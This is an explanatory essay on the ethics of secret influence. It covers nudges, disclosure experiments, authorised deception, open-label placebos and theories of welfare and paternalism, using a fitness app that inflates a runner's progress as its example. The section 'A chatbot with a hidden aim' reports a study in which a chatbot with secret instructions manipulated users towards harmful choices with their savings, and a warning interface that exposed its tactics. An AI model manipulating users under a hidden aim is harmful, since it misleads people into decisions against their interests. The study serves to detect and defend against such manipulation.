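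Hansen and Jespersen argue that the publicity principle is the right safeguard only for cases like the fake speed bump. In Philadelphia, planners burned ten sets of fake speed bumps into half a mile of road, and a month later the average speed had fallen from 38 to 23 miles per hour. Drivers could see how they had been influenced and object to it. Hansen and Jespersen still hold the planners responsible for side effects, for example if drivers learn to ignore real speed bumps.

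They are strictest about framing because other people will hold the patient responsible for a decision that appears to be her own, although her doctor steered her to it. The only exception they suggest is for enforcing important laws that protect other people from direct harm.

The cafeteria example also shows a practical use for disclosure. Employees may find that they have started eating unhealthy snacks between meals. If they know that their employer rearranged the cafeteria to cut calories, they can connect the two and ask for changes.

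Ivanković and Engelen keep Bovens's standard of a watchful person but ask how watchful ordinary people have to be. Governments would lose many useful nudges if each one had to be obvious to someone with no training. But having to learn to spot every nudge would leave people little attention for the decisions they care about. Training might not work anyway, since one study found that framing still affects careful thinkers. Experts could watch for nudges on everyone's behalf, but the rest of us would then depend on them.

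They argue that people should be able to look into a nudge when it matters to them and ignore it when it doesn't. This would require basic education about how such influence works, public debate about its aims, experts who can raise the alarm, and an online registry where the government lists the techniques it uses. Someone who objects to being steered towards organ donation could look up how the government does it, without having to think about nudges such as the lines painted on the road.

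People may also notice an influence too late. Drivers may brake for a pothole before they realise it is only painted on the road, though next time they will know. Ivanković and Engelen think that learning from experience isn't enough for weighty decisions like buying a house, where it would be wrong to catch people unawares even once. Yet they would let a government paint such potholes before a dangerous bend without telling drivers, because lives are at stake.

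People can't always resist an influence they know about. Christian Coons and Michael Weber imagine warning someone that you are about to forcibly inject him with a love potion. The warning doesn't excuse the injection, and may make it worse, because he will notice himself losing control. Ivanković and Engelen accept this point and don't endorse nudges that people can't resist even when they know about them.

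De Marco and Douglas raise the opposite doubt, arguing that a nudge can be easy to resist even for people who couldn't easily become aware of it. A diner who has come in for fries, for example, may walk past the salad without suspecting that somebody put it at eye level on purpose. If they are right, the case for disclosure can't rest only on helping people resist. Disclosure also lets people object and hold someone responsible, even when the influence had no effect on them.

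### Consent to unspecified deception

Psychologists have a similar problem with experiments, because a study of honesty may be worthless if the participants know that it is about honesty. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the value of the study justifies it and no honest method would work. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception (called debriefing) as early as they can, preferably at the end of each person's participation, and let people withdraw their data.

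Debriefing comes too late to count as consent. In a 2005 paper on placebo research, Franklin Miller, David Wendler and Leora Swartzman therefore recommended "authorised deception", in which researchers tell people beforehand that the description of the study is misleading in some way and that they will hear the truth afterwards. People can then refuse to take part, even though they don't know what the deception is. US federal rules set a similar condition for brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults. These can be exempt from the usual requirements, but if they involve deception, participants must agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them about the study's nature or purpose.

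Consent lets people refuse, while debriefing lets them correct their beliefs, complain, and check that the deception stayed within what they agreed to. Emile had little of either protection, because he agreed to nothing as a boy and the tutor's later account left out the tricks.

General consent can cover only what a person could reasonably have expected. Someone who agrees that researchers may mislead her about the purpose of a memory test hasn't agreed to a false diagnosis of dementia. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, writes that manipulation often leaves people with a "justified sense of ex post betrayal". A participant given the false diagnosis would have that sense, but one misled only about the test's purpose probably wouldn't. Debriefing can reveal whether people feel betrayed but not whether they are right to, since they might shrug off a serious wrong or resent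 a trick they had knowingly accepted.

Debriefing doesn't always remove the false belief. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and gave them made-up scores. The researchers then admitted that the scores had nothing to do with the participants' answers. People who had received high scores still rated their ability more highly than people who had received low ones. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions can persist. A runner who sees her true figures after several months might need a similar explanation.

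The comparison with research has limits. An experiment may take an hour, and participants don't usually base later decisions on what the researchers told them, whereas the runner would use the figures for months. Researchers also deceive people mainly to learn something, so they don't have to claim to know what is good for the participants.

### What the fitness company would have to say

Most of these proposals would let the company print the runner's best week in large type. They disagree about the false 5 per cent.

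The company could defend the practice by citing the benefits of running, but whether it passes a publicity test depends on how the company describes it. Saying "We give encouraging feedback" would upset nobody, but saying "We add two percentage points to your improvement" fails Kant's test if runners respond by subtracting two points, because the announcement then defeats the purpose. The company might pass Thaler and Sunstein's test even with the exact description, since that test only requires it to be able and willing to defend what it does. Bok would want to hear from the runners, some of whom bought the app to find out how fast they were.

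Unlike an imagined public, an independent reviewer could check that the company adds no more than two points and find out whether beginners are injuring themselves in races they aren't ready for. This is similar to a doctor informing a patient's representatives. But the reviewer can't consent on behalf of a competent adult, and the runner still wouldn't know what the company was doing.

A label saying that the figure is inflated would end the deception, and probably most of the figure's effect on the runner. Bovens asks only that a watchful runner be able to discover the inflation. She could time herself over a measured distance, though she may have bought the app to avoid doing that. Hansen and Jespersen would presumably be stricter, because she uses the figure to make deliberate decisions about her training and nothing on the screen suggests that it is wrong. By their standard, the company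 would need her consent to each inflated figure, and asking for it would reveal that the figure is inflated.

Consent in advance is more promising. When she signs up, the company could ask whether it may sometimes overstate her progress during the first three months, and promise to show her the true figures at the end. If she can say no and still use the app, she is in much the same position as someone who agrees to authorised deception. She may wonder about every figure, but she won't know which ones are too high. A line about "motivational feedback" in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, since hardly anyone who read it would expect false measurements.

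If the company never asked her, showing her the true figures a year later is still better than never showing her. She can correct her training, complain or delete the app. But by then she may have entered races based on the wrong figures, and she never had the chance to say she would rather know her real pace.

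## Does influence still work once it is disclosed?

The fitness company might reply that it couldn't have told the runner. If she had known that it was adding two points to her improvement, she would have ignored them, lost heart and stopped running. This is an argument from necessity, and most defences of secret influence depend on some version of it:

- Keeping an influence secret counts against it.
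- A large enough benefit can outweigh the secrecy, but only if the influencer couldn't have produced that benefit openly.
- This benefit would disappear if people knew about the influence.
- So if the benefit is large enough, the secrecy is justified.

The third premise is a factual claim that experiments can test. The argument fails if this premise is false, and even if it is true, the influencer still has to show that the benefit is large enough.

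Bovens expected the premise to be true of many nudges. Ivanković and Engelen report two reasons the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff gave for agreeing with him. People who discover that someone is steering them may resent it and resist, which psychologists call reactance. Or they may stop responding to a nudge once they understand how it works, as a smoker might stop finding the pictures on cigarette packets shocking. But disclosure could also make a nudge stronger, if people like its aim and cooperate.

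### Nudges with a warning attached

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined the results of 23 publications with 15,855 participants. The studies compared a hidden nudge with one that came with a message disclosing it. On average, people followed the disclosed nudges slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on people's attitudes, such as how they saw the nudge or whoever was behind it.

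This doesn't show that disclosure makes nudges stronger. The advantage disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that also included a group with no nudge. Small studies tended to report larger effects, and two corrections for this lowered the average to just below zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. Some of the disclosures also explicitly asked people to help the researchers, so their effect may not have come from disclosure alone.

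The evidence is also narrow. Of the 117 effects, 103 came from defaults, the options that apply if people do nothing, and most of the experiments took place online with little at stake. The results do suggest that disclosure doesn't eliminate the effect of a default. Michaelsen (2024) reached much the same conclusion in *Transparency and nudging*, but warned that problems with the studies' methods limit how widely it applies.

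A well-known experiment outside the 23 publications, reported in *Warning*, found a larger loss. In 2015, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that says which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, with an average age of about 50. The paper gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 two sentences later. Some received a form with boxes already ticked for comfort, and others received one with boxes already ticked for prolonging life.

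Among people who weren't told about the defaults beforehand, 46.9 per cent of the treatment choices favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 per cent when prolonging life was, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among people who first read an explanation of the defaults, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 per cent, a gap of about 10 points. Ivanković and Engelen take the study to show that disclosure doesn't significantly weaken defaults. Some of the drop may be due to chance, but the gap shrank by more than a third, so the study is weak evidence that disclosure made no difference.

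The warning was unusually thorough. It also told people that others had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat the ticked boxes as expert advice. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that disclosure might weaken the effect less if a hospital said it had chosen the comfort default because doctors recommend it.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), found that disclosing a default did not weaken its effect. In one experiment, 363 students imagined joining a social network and decided what personal information to share. They shared more when sharing was the default, whether or not they had read about its intended effect. In another, the researchers offered 210 people free hot chocolate in a university common area. When a sign disclosed the default and its purpose, 90 per cent took whipped cream if it came automatically and 2 per cent if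 they had to ask for it. Without the sign, the figures were 100 and 6 per cent.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) found a similar result for donations to protect the climate. In *Can nudges be transparent*, they tested a default contribution in the laboratory, telling some participants that the default might influence them, some what it was for, and some both. The default raised contributions, and none of the messages significantly changed its effect. In a working-paper version, however, they had described the findings on the message about possible influence as "somewhat inconclusive".

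There is less evidence from ordinary shops. In a 2016 study, Floor Kroese, David Marchiori and Denise de Ridder moved healthy snacks to the cash desk in two shops at a Dutch railway station and left a third shop unchanged. One of the rearranged shops also had a sign explaining why the snacks had been moved. Both rearranged shops sold more healthy food than before, but they did not sell less unhealthy food. Kawa, in a later paper on food nudges, puts the rise at almost 50 per cent. Because there was only one shop of each kind, it is hard to separate the effect of the sign from other differences between the shops.

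*Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer experiment, which ran for seven weeks at a take-away food vendor. The researchers put fruit at the front counter, made healthy bread rolls look more attractive and presented yoghurt as a popular choice, with and without a message disclosing the nudges. In the two comparisons that Bruns and colleagues took from this study, hidden and disclosed nudges had almost the same effect (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12).

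These results count against the claim that defaults need secrecy, but they don't show that people agreed with the nudge. Ivanković and Engelen say an influence might still work after disclosure either because people think its aim is legitimate or because they can't resist it even when they know about it. Steffel and colleagues favour something close to the second explanation. They think a default makes people look first for reasons to keep it, and that a warning doesn't teach them how to stop doing this. Asking people to say why they preferred one option or the other did reduce the default's effect.

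Loewenstein and colleagues found something similar when they told people about the defaults afterwards and gave them a blank form to fill in. The choices of people who had started with the comfort default still differed by 11 points from those of people who had started with the other default. Some may have come to believe in their first answers, and others may not have bothered to think again. In either case, telling the runner her true pace after a year might not lead her to the choices she would have made if she had never been given a false one.

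Disclosed influence may also work differently from secret influence. Someone who reads a sign explaining why the fruit is by the till may buy an apple because the sign reminds her that she wants to eat better. As Ivanković and Engelen point out, the intervention then works by giving her a reason, and is no longer a nudge in the narrow sense. Secrecy is then unnecessary for producing the benefit, but her purchase doesn't show whether the original psychological effect still works after disclosure.

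Nearly all of these studies measure what people chose, not whether it was good for them. Extra whipped cream isn't obviously a benefit, and Loewenstein and colleagues assigned the defaults at random rather than by what would benefit each person. The argument from necessity requires evidence that disclosing the influence would leave people worse off. A small fall in compliance doesn't show this, especially if the people who stop complying are the ones the nudge suited least.

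### Placebos that patients know are placebos

Placebos are a harder test, because they seem to depend on the patient believing they are real drugs. In an open-label placebo trial, doctors tell patients that the pill contains nothing active. Johannes Fendel and colleagues combined 60 randomised trials in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (2025) and found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.39 for outcomes that patients reported themselves, such as pain or tiredness, but only 0.09 for outcomes that someone else could measure.

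This difference matters because patients in such trials know whether they are getting the pill. Those who take it may want to give an encouraging answer, and those who get nothing may be disappointed. A patient's report is the natural way to measure pain, so the result has some value. But it provides little support for using open placebos to treat anything that doesn't depend on how the patient feels.

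A comparison with no treatment also can't show whether deception adds anything. In a 2010 trial of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave some patients openly labelled placebos and the rest no pills. After three weeks, 59 per cent of those who took the placebos reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of those who received no pills. The trial doesn't show how many would have felt better if they had been told the placebos were real medicine.

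Anthony Lembo and colleagues made a more useful comparison in 2021. They assigned 262 adults with the same condition to an open placebo, a double-blind placebo or no pills. Patients in the double-blind group knew they would receive either peppermint oil or a placebo, but not which. After six weeks, scores on a 500-point scale of symptom severity had fallen by 90.6 points with the open placebo, 100.3 with the blinded one and 52.3 without pills. The open placebo reduced scores by about 38 points more than no pills. Blinding added about 10 points, but this difference wasn't statistically significant and the true effect may be zero.

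However, nobody lied to the patients who took the blinded placebo. They had agreed to be uncertain about what they were taking, as in the authorised deception that some researchers recommend. Cosima Locher and colleagues included outright deception in a 2017 experiment with 160 healthy volunteers, who rated the pain of heat on their skin. Some received a cream that the researchers falsely described as a painkiller, and others received one openly described as a placebo. When the researchers also explained why a placebo might help, volunteers reported about as much pain with the open placebo as with the deceptive one. Without the explanation, they reported more pain with the open placebo.

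The explanation therefore seems to partly replace the lie, since it gives patients a reason to expect relief without telling them that the pill is a drug. A doctor could still mislead them by exaggerating the evidence, for instance by promising that placebos cure diseases when the trials mostly show changes in reported symptoms. But the trials undermine the assumption that doctors have to lie to produce a placebo effect, at least when the aim is to relieve symptoms.

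### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Influence on beliefs can be much more fragile. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) recruited 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot. Each participant chose a topic, such as managing money, and exchanged at least seven messages with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions with their savings.

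After the chatbot's third reply, an interface called DISARM warned 238 of the participants that the chatbot could be manipulative and labelled the replies that used a manipulative tactic. These participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

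Everyone rated how true they thought a statement about their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without the interface, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with it. The difference is about half a standard deviation, much larger than any effect a warning had on defaults in Steffel's experiments.

One reason for the difference may be that accepting advice means relying on the adviser, whereas leaving a box ticked need not involve relying on anyone's word. Learning that the adviser has a hidden aim is therefore a reason to doubt the advice.

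But the interface also gave people much more information than a cafeteria sign does. It displayed criticism of the chatbot's tactics and disclosed aims that might harm them, so they had good reason to reject what the chatbot said. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot openly used flattery to get people to save more. It also doesn't show which part of the interface made the difference, since Smith and colleagues tested all the parts together.

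The interface also had unusually good information because it took its labels from the chatbot's own record of its planned tactics. When Smith and colleagues had a language model try to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels barely agreed with those of human readers. An outsider would have to solve this problem before exposing a chatbot's tactics in ordinary use.

### Approval and trust

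People can approve of an influence they don't follow, or follow one from someone they don't trust. Steffel and colleagues asked 779 people to imagine renting a flat with optional upgrades that slightly raised the rent. The upgrades were either included unless the tenant removed them or left out unless the tenant added them. Some people learned beforehand how the landlord expected this to affect their choices.

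The landlord's default influenced people's choices just as much when they knew about it. They also rated the arrangement as fairer, at 5.58 out of 7 compared with 5.25 when he disclosed nothing. Yet people who knew what he wanted were less willing to give it to him, choosing 4.88 luxury upgrades on average instead of 6.12, whichever way he had set the default.

The timing of disclosure affected trust in a further experiment with 817 people. This time the landlord explained the default to everyone, either before or after they chose. The default worked equally well in both groups, but people who were told before choosing were more willing to deal with him again (4.71 out of 7, compared with 3.95). The difference was larger when he wanted to help the environment than when he wanted a tax break. A well-meaning influencer may therefore lose more trust by delaying disclosure than a self-interested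 one would. However, the landlord was imaginary, and the result may not apply to a company that someone has relied on for a year.

In the DISARM experiment, people who saw the warnings rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 for those who didn't. This drop was an improvement because the chatbot's intentions were bad. People's willingness to act on its advice also fell, but less than their opinion of its ethics, so some may have distrusted it and still planned to do what it suggested.

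Both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less after learning, at the end of the study, what the chatbot had been trying to do. Sidgwick expected similar damage to trust in doctors if their lies became known. This loss of trust is a harm caused by deceiving people, but it doesn't support the argument from necessity, which holds only if the *benefit* depends on secrecy. Someone who hides a method of influence only to keep people from thinking less of him is protecting himself.

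### False statements and honest alternatives

Almost none of this evidence concerns lies like the fitness company's. A default or fruit beside a till can work without anyone believing anything false, but if the company labelled the runner's 5 per cent figure as false, she would no longer have a reason to believe it.

Some of the figure's influence might remain. Steffel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a number affected people's estimates even when they knew it was irrelevant or manipulative. The students who judged suicide notes also kept some faith in their invented scores. But if the figure still affected the runner when she knew it was false, that would hardly show that she had accepted its influence, and she would have good reason to want it off her screen.

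The company is therefore right that its false figure needs secrecy, but so does almost any lie, including a swindler's. The company needs to show that the runner couldn't get the benefit without the lie. To do this, it would have to compare the false figure with the best honest encouragement it could offer, not just with the same figure labelled as false. For example, it could show her best week in large type, let her join a running club, or ask at sign-up whether she would like it to exaggerate now and then.

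A fair trial would randomly assign beginners to one of these or to the secret 5 per cent, then follow them for at least a year. It would record how often they ran, their injuries and how they felt about running. If the comparison group saw only a list of times, the lie would look more necessary than it is.

Ivanković and Engelen suggest that when disclosure weakens a nudge, people have probably come to see it as contrary to their own reasons and goals, so the lost effect is generally good. That is plausible for a default, but less so for the runner, who may want to keep running but find a true figure less exciting than a false one. Her case is the strongest kind for the argument from necessity, because the lost effect wouldn't show that she rejected the aim. Even so, somebody would have to try honest methods first. Wolmar never told Saint-Preux what he had told Claire, so he never found out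 whether the truth would have worked.

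## Who decides whether the person is better off?

A year-long trial of the fitness app might show that beginners who saw the false 5 per cent ran more often and enjoyed it more, but also injured themselves more and knew less about their real pace. Whether they were better off depends on how much each of these things counts, and the company would normally be the one to decide. It could choose among several standards, which roughly follow the main philosophical theories of welfare:

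- *Present wishes*: influence benefits a person if it gets her more of what she wants now.
- *Informed wishes*: it benefits her if it gets her what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly.
- *Pleasure*: it benefits her if it makes her life more enjoyable on balance.
- *Objective goods*: it benefits her if it brings her more of the things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, friendship and knowledge.

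Suppose the beginner bought the app mainly to find out her pace, and the inflated figure gives her a happy and healthy year of running. The lie was good for her by the pleasure standard but bad by her present wishes, because she wanted the true figure most. On a list of objective goods, she gained health and lost knowledge, and we can't tell from the list how to weigh one against the other.

Informed wishes are harder to apply. If she knew all the facts, she would know her real pace, and the false figure wouldn't encourage her. We therefore have to ask what a well-informed version of her would want for her actual, less informed self, as the philosopher Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s. That version might be happy for her to be fooled for a few months or might be appalled. The company can't ask her without revealing that the figure is false.

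The choice of standard also determines how far an influencer may go. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin calls paternalists weak if they correct only people's means, and strong if they also override people's ends. A weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience. A strong one would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair to safety. A standard based on informed wishes seems to allow only weak paternalism, while one based on objective goods can also justify the strong kind.

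The line between them is blurry, though. In an earlier article, *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin imagines a man who knows the accident statistics and still thinks that fastening his seat belt isn't worth the bother. Dworkin suspects that this man is weighing things irrationally, because after a bad accident he would admit that the inconvenience had been trivial. Dworkin says he doesn't fasten his own belt either, though he agrees that he should. Making Dworkin buckle up would help him act on his own judgment, whereas making the other man do it would replace his judgment with someone else's, based on a prediction that he would change his mind.

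A person's good may also include being respected as someone who makes her own decisions. If so, hidden influence always harms her in one way, even if it benefits her overall. On a pure pleasure theory, this lack of respect doesn't harm her unless she finds out.

### Amélie and unwanted happiness

The philosopher Kate Manne goes further in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper she presented at Bowling Green State University's 2012 *Manipulation* workshop. She argues that unwanted help is hardly ever a benefit. Her main example is the French film *Amélie*, whose shy heroine secretly sets out to make other people happy. Amélie engineers a love affair between two people and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died in an accident.

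Manne finds this creepy. Amélie means well and the results are mostly pleasant, but Manne thinks the people she manipulated would have had a fair complaint if they had found out. Her explanation goes roughly like this:

- A good thing benefits you only if you are willing to have it.
- You may be unwilling to have it at all, or unwilling to have it come to you in a certain way.
- So if you are unwilling in either respect, someone who secretly arranges it for you doesn't benefit you, however pleasant it is.
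- At best you end up no worse off, so there is no benefit to weigh against the wrong of manipulating you.

Being willing, in this sense, is different from having an appetite. Your mouth may water at walnuts you are saving for guests. You might be sure to enjoy a love affair and still not want one now, because you are getting over somebody or have work to finish. Even if you are looking for love, you may not want your friends to arrange a dinner party so that you sit beside someone they have picked.

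Manne calls this the veto power view. On this view, there are objective goods, such as love, knowledge and pleasure, but each of us can turn them down. This doesn't imply that whatever we want is good for us, since someone could want to be miserable.

A defender of the pleasure standard could reply that Amélie did benefit people and merely broke a moral rule against interfering. Manne answers with a story about Frank, who gives his acquaintance Jane stolen sapphire earrings, which she likes. Frank, who stole them, has acted wrongly, but he has wronged their owner, not Jane. If Amélie had only broken a rule, the people she helped would be like Jane and have no complaint of their own, but Manne thinks they plainly have one.

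This argument creates a difficulty for Manne's own view. She doubts that people have a complaint unless someone has damaged their interests. But if an unwanted good leaves a person as well off as before, and they never find out, nothing has damaged their interests. Manne can say that manipulation often does harm, and that Amélie has the vice of treating people as playthings, but neither point shows that someone who came to no harm has a complaint. It may be better to accept that people can have a complaint even when their interests are undamaged. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who naps in your bed while you are out and leaves no trace. The stranger has wronged you without making your life worse.

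Once we separate whether a person has a right to object from whether he is better off, we need the veto power view to explain less. If someone secretly pays off a proud friend's debt, knowing that he would have refused the money, the friend has every right to be angry, but he still seems better off without the debt.

Manne allows two exceptions. First, a secret plan is acceptable if the planner has good reason to think the person would welcome it, as with a surprise party. Amélie had no such reason, because she barely knew the people she was helping. Second, when someone is so depressed that her interests have "shriveled to a nub", it may be right to override the few she has left to give her new ones. Manne means this as a last resort in emergencies.

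The exception for surprises matters because most people have never heard of a secret plan and so have no attitude towards it. If a benefit required actual willingness, an unexpected inheritance couldn't benefit anyone. If instead it is enough that the person *would* be willing, the influencer has to predict what she would say if asked. This is close to the standard of informed wishes, except that the prediction must cover the method as well as the result.

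The question is harder when the person is glad afterwards. Suppose you didn't want a love affair, Amélie arranged one anyway, and now you are delighted. Manne says that Amélie changed your interests rather than served the ones you had. That seems right about the day you met your lover. But you are willing now, so by Manne's own account the love is good for you from now on. Manne needs a further reason to give your earlier unwillingness more weight than years of willing happiness, and her exception for depression shows that she doesn't always give it more weight.

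### Better off "as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say people should be better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to stop planners from imposing their own tastes, and it works well when people have a clear aim they are failing to reach. Sunstein mentions a smoker who desperately wants to quit. If a hidden influence helps him quit, he will probably judge himself better off, though he may still object to the method.

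But planners also use nudges where people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Imagine a diner who takes fruit or cake, whichever is in front. We can't tell from his choices which he judges to be better. Thaler and Sunstein would ask what he would choose if he had full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control, so their test again relies on informed wishes.

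In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that there may be no answer to what a person really wants. In their view, economists who look for one imagine a perfectly rational person inside each of us, whose consistent preferences we would discover if we could remove the distortions of our psychology. But a diner with perfect information and self-control might still prefer whichever dessert he saw first. He hasn't made a mistake about calories or failed to follow his own plan, so his preference may still depend on the display even when he makes no errors.

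This objection is much stronger for a dessert than for the smoker, who may have tried to quit four times and told his family how much he wants to. Sunstein accepted part of it in 2018, writing that the standard doesn't identify a single best nudge when people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, or when the nudge itself shapes their later preferences. The planner then has to decide. The planner may have a good reason to put the fruit in front, such as preventing heart disease, but is then relying on a view about what is good for people and can't claim to be following their own judgment.

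### Approval after the fact

Someone who can't find out what a person wants before influencing her might wait to see whether she approves later. In his 1972 article, Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see they were wise. He uses this idea to limit parents' power. For adults, he turns to what fully rational people would agree to in advance as a sort of insurance against their own weaknesses.

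Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) argues that paternalism in general is justified by the person's actual consent, which can come before or after the interference. She need not have given it, as long as she would when asked. Critics found this baffling, because people normally consent to what is about to happen. They also pointed out that she might be killed by lightning before she could approve.

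Chwang (2009) replies in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that ordinary consent has similar problems. A surgeon may have excellent evidence that her patient agreed to an operation when in fact he refused. If we judge the surgeon by what she could reasonably expect, we should judge someone who relies on later consent the same way.

Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. In an example he takes from Donald VanDeVeer, a gang knocks you out, so you miss a plane that then explodes. You are glad you missed it, but you can still demand compensation from the gang. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim against the person who interfered, whether or not you are pleased about what happened.

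Defenders of secret influence often treat these two attitudes as one. If the runner is glad to be fit, that is some evidence that she is better off, but she may still want her money back. If she says she doesn't mind what the company did, she may have forgiven it without having gained anything. The company would need her to hold both attitudes to show that it benefited her and that she has no complaint.

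The company would also have to tell her what it had done, because nobody can approve of a trick they have never heard of. If it keeps the secret, it never finds out whether it was wrong to expect her approval. If it really expects runners to approve, it could tell some of them and count how many do.

Later disapproval isn't always decisive either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses Mill's example of someone pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. If the man condemns the rescue afterwards, that doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason not to do it to him again.

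The most serious problem is that an influence may produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. A scientist who brainwashes people into approving of the brainwashing has not justified it. Chwang says the victim's earlier opinion should count for more, but he sees that this won't work for children, who often had none. Almost every successful upbringing instils the values by which the child later approves of it. He therefore suggests that approval counts only if it came from the person's own reasoning, and leaves the details to others.

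Emile shows how much those details matter. The tutor trains Emile's reason very well and doesn't bypass it. But when Emile asks himself whether he has had a good upbringing, he reasons from ideas about nature, women and society that he got from the tutor. Chwang's suggestion rules out the brainwasher, but not obviously someone who leaves your reasoning intact and chooses the ideas it starts from.

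The strength of Emile's approval as evidence depends on how much more likely pupils are to approve of this kind of upbringing when the resulting life suits them than when it doesn't. Suppose nine in ten approve when it suits them, and nine in ten also approve when it doesn't. Emile's approval is then no evidence either way. If only three in ten approved when the life didn't suit them, approval would be three times as likely from a well-suited pupil. Someone who began with even odds that the life suited Emile could then raise them to three to one, a probability of 75 per cent.

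But to find these proportions, we would need another way to tell which pupils' lives suit them. Later approval can therefore support a claim about someone's welfare, but it can't be all the claim means.

### Two ways of life, rated twice

Suppose Clara rates life in town at 6 out of 10 and life in the country at 4. Her brother thinks she would be better off in the country. For a year, he secretly makes her evenings in town dull and her weekends in the country delightful. By the end, she rates life in town at 3 and life in the country at 8, and she moves to the country.

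| Standard | What it compares | Result of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes before the influence | Country 4, town 6 | 2 points worse |
| Wishes after the influence | Country 8, town 3 | 5 points better |
| Her rating, at each time, of the life she is living | Country 8 after, town 6 before | 2 points better |
| Informed wishes | The ratings she would have given if she had known both lives well | Unknown |
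| Pleasure | How much she enjoys each life | 2 points better, if her ratings track enjoyment |
| Objective goods | Her health, friendships and so on in each place | Unknown |
| Manne's veto power view | Whether she was willing to move, and to be steered like this | No benefit to the earlier Clara if she wasn't |
| Later approval | What she says when she learns what her brother did | Probably favourable |

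If we go by her present wishes, we get opposite answers depending on when we ask. Comparing her ratings of 8 and 6 may be a fair compromise, but only if she used the scale the same way both times. If she has become more generous in her ratings, the 2-point difference doesn't show that she is better off.

The brother would no doubt prefer to quote the country's 5-point lead over the town. Before the influence the country was 2 points behind, so it has gained 7 points relative to the town. Only 4 of these come from Clara liking the country more. The other 3 come from her liking the town less, which is a loss if she ever has to go back there.

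Her informed wishes depend on why she gave the country a 4. She may never have spent more than a night there, and might have given it a 7 if she had. In that case her brother corrected a mistake, which he could have done by inviting her to stay. If she knew the country well and still gave it a 4, he changed her tastes.

Suppose instead that Clara's sister, who prefers the town, had acted first and arranged the opposite. After a year Clara rates the town at 8 and the country at 3, stays where she is and approves just as warmly. Either intervention would lead to the same approval and the same 5-point margin, so her approval can't show which was right. Only her original ratings were unaffected by both, and they favour the town by 2 points.

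Both of them can say that Clara now rates her own life at 8 instead of 6. But anyone could raise her rating by persuading her to be content with what she already had, as Wolmar did with his servants. Any influencer, human or software, can do the same if its success is measured by ratings it can change.

Clara's 8 would be much better evidence for her brother if the opposite shaping had failed. Suppose the sister had tried just as hard for a year, and Clara had still rated the town at 6 and the country at 5. Her enthusiasm for the country would then come partly from Clara herself or from the country.

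### Mill's argument from knowledge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave a reason to leave such decisions to the person concerned, even if we can't agree on a standard. He argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and usually care more about how their lives go. Others have to rely on generalisations, which may be false or not fit the case, so if they interfere, they will probably do it wrongly.

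Mill was writing about compulsion, but Sunstein applies the argument to manipulation. If people know their own interests best, someone who wants to help them can give them information and let them choose. When he manipulates them instead, we should wonder whether he is serving himself. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) similarly argues that outsiders are likely to lack important information about the lives they are trying to direct. Secrecy makes this worse. Someone we openly force to do something can tell us it is making her miserable, but Clara doesn't know her brother has a plan, so she can't tell him it is hurting her.

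Dworkin points out that this argument can support only a presumption, since it depends on what people actually know. Mill's critics doubted that people knew so much. James Fitzjames Stephen complained that Mill had no proof, and H. L. A. Hart thought Mill had credited everyone with the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are fairly fixed and not easily stimulated from outside. Julie was wrong about her own feelings, but so was Wolmar, who had studied her for years. A person's mistakes about herself therefore don't show that somebody else knows better.

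Mill himself recognised exceptions when he wrote about economics. He thought that people are poor judges of their own interests when they make an irrevocable decision about the distant future without any relevant experience, and that those who most need education often want it least. The first exception is fairly narrow and doesn't cover the runner, who can stop whenever she likes. The second is more dangerous, because anyone who looks down on other people's tastes can use it.

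Dworkin finds another argument in Mill, one that evidence of people's mistakes cannot refute. Mill held that a person's way of living is best because it is his own, whether or not he chose it wisely. Someone who accepts this may agree that Clara's brother knew where she would be happiest and still think he took something valuable from her.

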